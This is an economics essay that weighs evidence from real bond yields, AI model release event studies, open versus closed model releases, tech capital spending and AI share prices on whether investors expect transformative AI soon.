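Real interest rates have risen since Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote about them. The 30-year yield on US inflation-linked bonds was 1.6% at the end of 2022 and averaged 2.66% in April 2026 (St. Louis Fed, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*, 2026). The ten-year yield rose from 2.04% in May to 2.64% in September (St. Louis Fed, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*, 2026). If the 30-year yield rose even half as much over those months, it reached about 3%.

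In Chow and colleagues' model, a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 adds 1.1 percentage points to the 30-year rate, almost exactly as much as the rate rose between 2022 and April 2026. But the model puts the rate at 2.8% when nobody expects transformative AI, and the April yield was slightly below that. The rise is therefore consistent with the market taking AGI somewhat more seriously than in 2022, even though the model can explain the current level without giving AGI any weight. Neither comparison is strong evidence, because other factors move real rates by at least as much.

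### Other reasons for higher yields

Government borrowing is probably the most important of these. US government debt held by the public grew from about $24 trillion at the end of 2022 to more than $30 trillion. The Federal Reserve also cut its own bond holdings by more than $1 trillion, so other investors had to hold those bonds too. Research on central-bank purchases implies that each extra $1 trillion of bonds raises the ten-year rate by roughly 0.1 to 0.4 points. An extra $7 trillion could explain most of the rise even if AI had no effect, although this overstates the effect of borrowing because savings grew as well.

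The Federal Reserve's short-term rate is a less likely cause, because it was lower in early November 2026, at 3.88% (*Selected Interest Rates*, Federal Reserve, 2026), than at the end of 2022, when it was about 4.3%.

AI could also have raised yields without anyone expecting AGI. Five large technology companies plan to spend $755 billion in 2026, mostly on data centers, and they borrow some of the money. When they sell long-term bonds, they compete with the government for the same savers. The same research suggests that borrowing $400 billion this way would raise yields by 0.04 to 0.16 percentage points, a small effect that would add up if they borrowed as much every year.

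Halperin and his coauthors revised their paper in June 2026. They kept their main argument, according to Andrews and Farboodi (2025) in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, but accepted that uncertainty about future income could lower rates by making people save more. An appendix lists other exceptions, such as people who don't look far ahead. These exceptions make low rates weaker evidence against AGI than Halperin's 2023 post suggested.

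### How yields move when a new AI model comes out

Many things affect the level of yields, so Andrews and Farboodi studied how yields change when news about AI arrives. Investors learn from a new AI model how quickly the technology is improving. If they think AI could transform the economy, long-term yields should move around the release date. Other news arrives on the same days, but its effects should mostly cancel out over many releases.

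The July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They chose these four laboratories because their models were most often near the top of Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The first is the release of ChatGPT, and 16 of the 30 dates are in 2025.

Researchers found that yields on ordinary US government bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks after an AI model release. Yields on inflation-linked bonds fell too. The decline usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, which is plausible because some outsiders see new models early. For example, METR, an organization that tests AI systems, received GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

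A fall of 0.1 percentage points in yield raises the price of a bond that pays out in 20 years by about 2%, which is a large move for one piece of news. In Chow and colleagues' model, yields should rise when investors come to expect AGI sooner, so the fall is also in the opposite direction from the model's prediction.

To gauge what people learned about AI from each release, Andrews and Farboodi used a Metaculus question about when the first general AI system would appear. Forecasters' median date moved closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the other 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17 releases where the date moved closer.

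### Could the pattern be a coincidence?

Andrews and Farboodi tested this in two main ways. First, they replaced the real release dates with random dates from the same years 5,000 times and counted how often yields moved as much as they did around the real dates. Second, they kept the release dates but shifted the yield data forward or backward by up to 199 trading days. The second test accounts for the possibility that one laboratory's release prompted another's, but it can't use releases after early July 2025.

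The table shows how often chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed, after correcting for the many bonds examined. A lower figure is stronger evidence. The windows extend 15 or 30 trading days on each side of a release.

| Releases | Random dates, 15 days | Random dates, 30 days | Shifted yields, 15 days | Shifted yields, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 3.9% | 13.2% | 8.0% | 15.0% |
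| 17 that brought the AI date closer | 0.7% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| 13 that pushed it further away | 98% | 74% | 100% | 100% |

The evidence is fairly good for the 17 releases over the shorter window, and weaker otherwise. Over the shorter window, yields tended to fall most around the releases that brought the Metaculus date forward most. For the ten-year inflation-linked bond, the rank correlation between the two changes was 0.61, where 1 would mean that the releases were in exactly the same order on both measures. Over the longer window it was only 0.22, which could easily be chance.

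Andrews and Farboodi got similar results when they left out any single release, including GPT-4, which came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, when yields were moving for other reasons. When they left out two or three of the 17 releases, yields still fell around the rest, though for some combinations the fall was no longer statistically significant. The pattern for longer-term bonds remained after they controlled for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news.

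A harder problem is that the releases came close together in 2025. Sixteen windows of 31 trading days add up to 496 days, but the year had only about 250 trading days, so a typical day fell within two windows. Andrews and Farboodi assume that the effects of different releases add together. That is reasonable, but few ordinary days remain in 2025 for comparison.

An earlier version from September 2025 covered only releases from 2023 and 2024. In its abstract, Andrews and Farboodi reported a similar fall in yields and interpreted it as a sign of lower expected growth, a lower chance of extreme outcomes such as extinction or unlimited abundance, or both. The 2026 version adds later releases, accounts for the overlapping windows, separates the releases by their effect on forecasts, and presents the earlier interpretation as only one of several.

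### Did investors become more pessimistic about growth?

Applying the earlier interpretation to the new results leads to an implausible conclusion. In the simplest version of Andrews and Farboodi's model, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or about 1.5 points over 30 releases. US consumption per person normally grows by about 2% a year, so investors would have to believe that three years of rapid AI progress had removed most of that growth.

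The other possibility in the model is that each release lowered the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance by about 0.1 percentage points. Over 30 releases, that chance would have fallen by 2.9 points, so investors would have had to put it at 2.9% or more at the start. Few of them seem to have believed that in 2022.

Andrews and Farboodi tested whether extreme outcomes alone could explain how bond prices moved around AI model releases. An ordinary bond and an inflation-linked bond that pay out on the same day in 2045 will both be worthless if everyone is dead by then. A change in the chance of extinction should therefore change both prices by the same percentage. Ordinary long-term bonds gained more than inflation-linked ones, so something else must have changed as well. Investors may have begun to expect lower long-run inflation.

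The model also doesn't explain why yields fell after good news about AI but didn't rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news wasn't really bad. On another Metaculus question, about whether AI would match human intelligence before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 releases that brought the general AI date closer. It also rose by 0.5 points around the other 13, so those may have been mildly encouraging too. However, most of these changes date from 2022 and 2023, because by late 2023 forecasters already put the probability above 95%.

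### Open models and closed models

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) repeated the exercise with more open models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own computers. Almost all the models in the original study were closed, meaning only their makers could do this. The new sample had 24 closed models and 23 open ones, including models from Meta, Alibaba and Mistral.

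Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the typical closed release, as in the original study, but rose by about 0.1 points around the typical open one. With both kinds together, the change was close to zero. If that is right, AI progress as a whole may have had little lasting effect on yields, and the original study found a large cumulative fall because it left out open releases.

Open models are usually less advanced than closed ones, but Björkegren found that neither a model's performance nor its distance from the most advanced systems made much difference to yields. Many open models are Chinese, but this also made little difference among open releases. The gap between open and closed releases is the most reliable result, while the rise in yields around open releases is sometimes hard to distinguish from the general trend.

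Growth alone does not easily explain this, because open and closed models use very similar technology. Investors may expect open models to spread the benefits of AI widely and closed models to concentrate them in a few companies. Ordinary savers would then save less if they expected to share in the gains and more if they expected to lose out, as in Maresca's model. Or companies may borrow more after an open release to run the model themselves.

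Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models are open. Yields still fell around releases that brought the expected AI date closer, but the evidence was weaker. There are too few releases so far to tell whether openness matters.

### How good news about AI could make government debt safer

Faster growth could also lower yields by improving the US government's finances. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, an April 2026 post by Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig, compares government debt to a mortgage-backed bond. Future taxes minus future spending back the debt, as homeowners' payments back the bond.

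Growth affects tax revenue much more than spending. According to an official estimate, if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly over ten years, the government would collect $572 billion less in taxes, but its mandatory spending, on programs such as pensions and health care, would fall by only $43 billion. Faster growth therefore leaves much more money for bondholders.

They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of growth a year would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%. The post puts the resulting fall in yields at about 0.7 points in one place and 1.01 points in another. In the earlier sample of 17 releases, the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 points over fifteen days. On their figures, a release could cause that drop by raising expected growth by only about 0.01 points a year, which is much easier to believe than a fall in expected growth.

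Their estimate seems high, though. Wachter and Wachter discuss the same effect and calculate that two extra percentage points of annual growth, twenty times as much, might offset 0.2 to 0.4 points of the rise in interest rates. Kung and Paron also warn that Congress might spend the windfall on tax cuts, as it did in 2001 and 2003.

Andrews and Farboodi checked the price of insurance against a US government default. If AI news had made the debt safer, this insurance should have become cheaper around the releases, but they found no clear pattern. The test isn't conclusive, because governments can also use inflation to reduce the real value of their debts, which the insurance doesn't cover. But lower inflation risk would reduce yields on ordinary bonds more than on inflation-linked ones, and yields on both fell.

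Even if the effect is real, it couldn't hide a widespread belief in AGI. It can lower yields only until investors consider the debt completely safe, and under the Ramsey rule, growth of 30% a year would raise yields by far more.

Another explanation is that the gains from AI go mostly to rich households, which save a larger share of their income than others do. In the economist Ricardo Caballero's model of an AI boom, these households save much of the extra money, which lowers interest rates. Andrews and Farboodi note that this explanation, unlike Maresca's, is compatible with nearly everyone getting richer.

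All these explanations can produce the same fall in yields, so the event studies can't show what investors expect AI to do. They do show that bond investors probably pay attention to AI, which wasn't clear in January 2023, when a trader said nobody in his market talked about it.

### What companies' investment plans imply

Wachter and Wachter looked instead at technology companies' spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle would lose enormous sums on their data centers unless AI became much more productive, so their spending should show how much more productive their managers expect AI to become.

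The calculation starts with the $155 billion that the five companies invested in 2022. Wachter and Wachter assume that a quarter of AI equipment wears out each year and that the companies were only replacing it, so they owned 155 / 0.25 = $620 billion of equipment. Suppose managers then learn that AI is m times as productive as before and want m times as much equipment. In the first year, they replace $155 billion and buy another 620 × (m − 1). In each of the next three years, they replace a quarter of the larger stock. Actual and expected spending from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion, so

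155 + 620(m − 1) + 3 × 155m = 2,452

which gives m = 2.7. Nearly half of the total is an estimate for 2027, for which none of the companies had given an official figure.

The jump varies widely by company. It is 2.0 for Amazon and 6.1 for Oracle, which owned very little AI equipment in 2022.

Wachter and Wachter then ask what would happen if AI made further jumps of the same size. They assume a 50% chance of a jump in each of 2029 and 2030. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty about a yes-or-no event, and did not derive it from prices or spending.

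| Further jumps by 2030 | Probability | Extra GDP from AI by 2030 | AI's share of the economy | Rise in the safe interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% | 0.18 points |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% | 0.37 points |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% | 0.55 points |

The last column assumes that AI's share of the economy stays at its 2030 level and that investors are moderately risk-averse. Even after two more jumps, the safe rate rises by about half as much as the 30-year real yield did between 2022 and April 2026.

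Wachter and Wachter use share prices to estimate the chance of a jump in the years after 2030. In May 2026, a year's dividends on the S&P 500 were about 1% of the share price. They assume that investors want a real return of about 8%, so the other 7% has to come from growth in dividends. A jump makes AI 170% more productive, so a 4% chance of one each year gives average growth of about 0.04 × 170% = 6.8%, close to the 7% needed.

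That 4% probably overstates what investors expect from AI, because it attributes all the growth in dividends to AI. Companies' profits were growing long before chatbots existed, and share buybacks also raise dividends per share. If 3 percentage points of the 7% had other causes, the chance of a jump would be only about 2.4% a year.

The estimate of 2.7 has stronger support, because companies have already spent much of the money. But managers can be wrong, as they were when telephone companies laid too much fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers may also overspend in a race that only some of them can win.

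The first row of the table is the most useful for judging how much investment depends on an expectation of AGI. One jump in productivity justifies all the spending planned up to 2027, and if AI never improves that much again, it adds only about 5% to GDP by 2030. A manager who doesn't believe AGI is possible could therefore approve all of these data centers.

### AI shares rose quickly and then fell

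AI shares moved much more than bonds did in 2026. Even after its July crash, the chip index that Morrow and Towfighi described was about 50% higher than at the start of April.

The cloud companies whose shares fell sharply in October, such as Nebius and SharonAI, are smaller and riskier than Nvidia or Microsoft, so AI shares as a whole probably fell less.

A loss of faith in AGI alone is unlikely to explain such large falls. Suppose a share would be worth $300 if AGI arrived soon and $100 if it didn't. An investor who puts the chance of AGI arriving soon at 20% would pay $140. If she then ruled that out, she would still pay $100, a fall of 29%. Lost faith could explain SharonAI's 58% fall only if AGI would raise the company's value by far more than in this example, or if investors had been very confident it was coming.

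Debt is a simpler explanation for part of the fall. If a company's data centers are worth $100 million and it owes $60 million, its shares are worth $40 million. If the data centers then lose a fifth of their value, the shares fall by half, to $20 million. Some investors feared a slowdown in AI development. That would delay AGI, but it would hurt an indebted cloud company much sooner, by reducing next year's orders.

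Higher interest rates may have contributed too. Suppose investors want a return of 8% on a share whose $1 yearly dividend grows by 5% a year. They will pay 1 / (0.08 − 0.05) = $33.30. Real yields rose by 0.6 percentage points between May and September. If investors want 8.6% as a result, the price falls 17% to $27.80, even though the company's prospects haven't changed.

Bond yields and share prices also did not move together consistently. The ten-year real yield rose in June, near the end of the boom in chip shares, and rose again in July as those shares crashed. If changing beliefs about AGI had driven both markets, the relationship would probably have been steadier.

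Model releases offer a cleaner test. If Nvidia's share price depended heavily on how soon investors expected AGI, it should have risen around the 17 releases that brought the Metaculus date closer. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear effect on Nvidia or the S&P 500, but Nvidia's shares move so much that the test could easily miss one. If they typically move 3% a day, they would typically move about 23% over 60 trading days, and the average over 17 separate releases would still vary by about 6% by chance. Nvidia would have had to gain more than 11% on average around these releases for the effect to stand out.

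### Three explanations for the same prices

Real yields are still far below the level Chow and colleagues would expect if most investors believed in near-term AGI. This could be because few investors expect AGI, because those who do lack the money to move prices, or because bond yields don't measure expectations of AGI.

These explanations can produce the same yield. Suppose the 30-year real rate is 2.7% but would be 2.4% if nobody expected AGI, and that the rate is an average of the rates different investors would accept, weighted by the capital they actively trade. An investor who expects AGI to make her rich or kill her wants 5.4%, as in Chow and colleagues' model with Cotra's forecast. One who expects AGI to make him poor wants to save so much that he would accept 0%, about what Chen's figures imply.

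| Explanation | Capital that expects AGI | Active capital wanting 5.4% | Active capital wanting 2.4% | Active capital wanting 0% | Resulting rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few investors expect AGI | 10% | 10% | 90% | None | 2.7% |
| Believers can't use most of their capital | 40% | 10% | 90% | None | 2.7% |
| Believers disagree about what AGI will do | 55% | 30% | 45% | 25% | 2.7% |

In the second row, most of the believers' money is in pension funds and banks that must hold bonds whatever their managers think. In the third row, investors who expect AGI hold more than half of all capital, but they fall into two groups whose effects largely cancel out.

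The event studies mostly support the third explanation. If good news about AI lowers yields, low yields can't be good evidence that investors reject AGI. The support is only moderate because the pattern may disappear once open models are included, and a model release may change investors' expectations for ordinary AI products more than their expectations for AGI.

There is less evidence about the second. Andrews and Farboodi found no unusual amount of trading in government bonds around model releases, but purchases large enough to move yields could have gone unnoticed in the trading records. By the earlier estimates, $250 billion to $1 trillion of purchases could lower yields by 0.1 points. Spread over 30 trading days, they would add only about 1% to 3% to a market where investors trade roughly $1 trillion of bonds a day. The finding therefore doesn't show that investors revised their opinions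 together, as in the no-trade theorem, or that believers needed little capital to move the price.

A survey of bond investors could distinguish between the three explanations better than more price data could. It would need to cover when they expect AGI, how much money they control, how much of it they are free to trade, and whether they would buy or sell long-term bonds if they became convinced that AGI was five years away.
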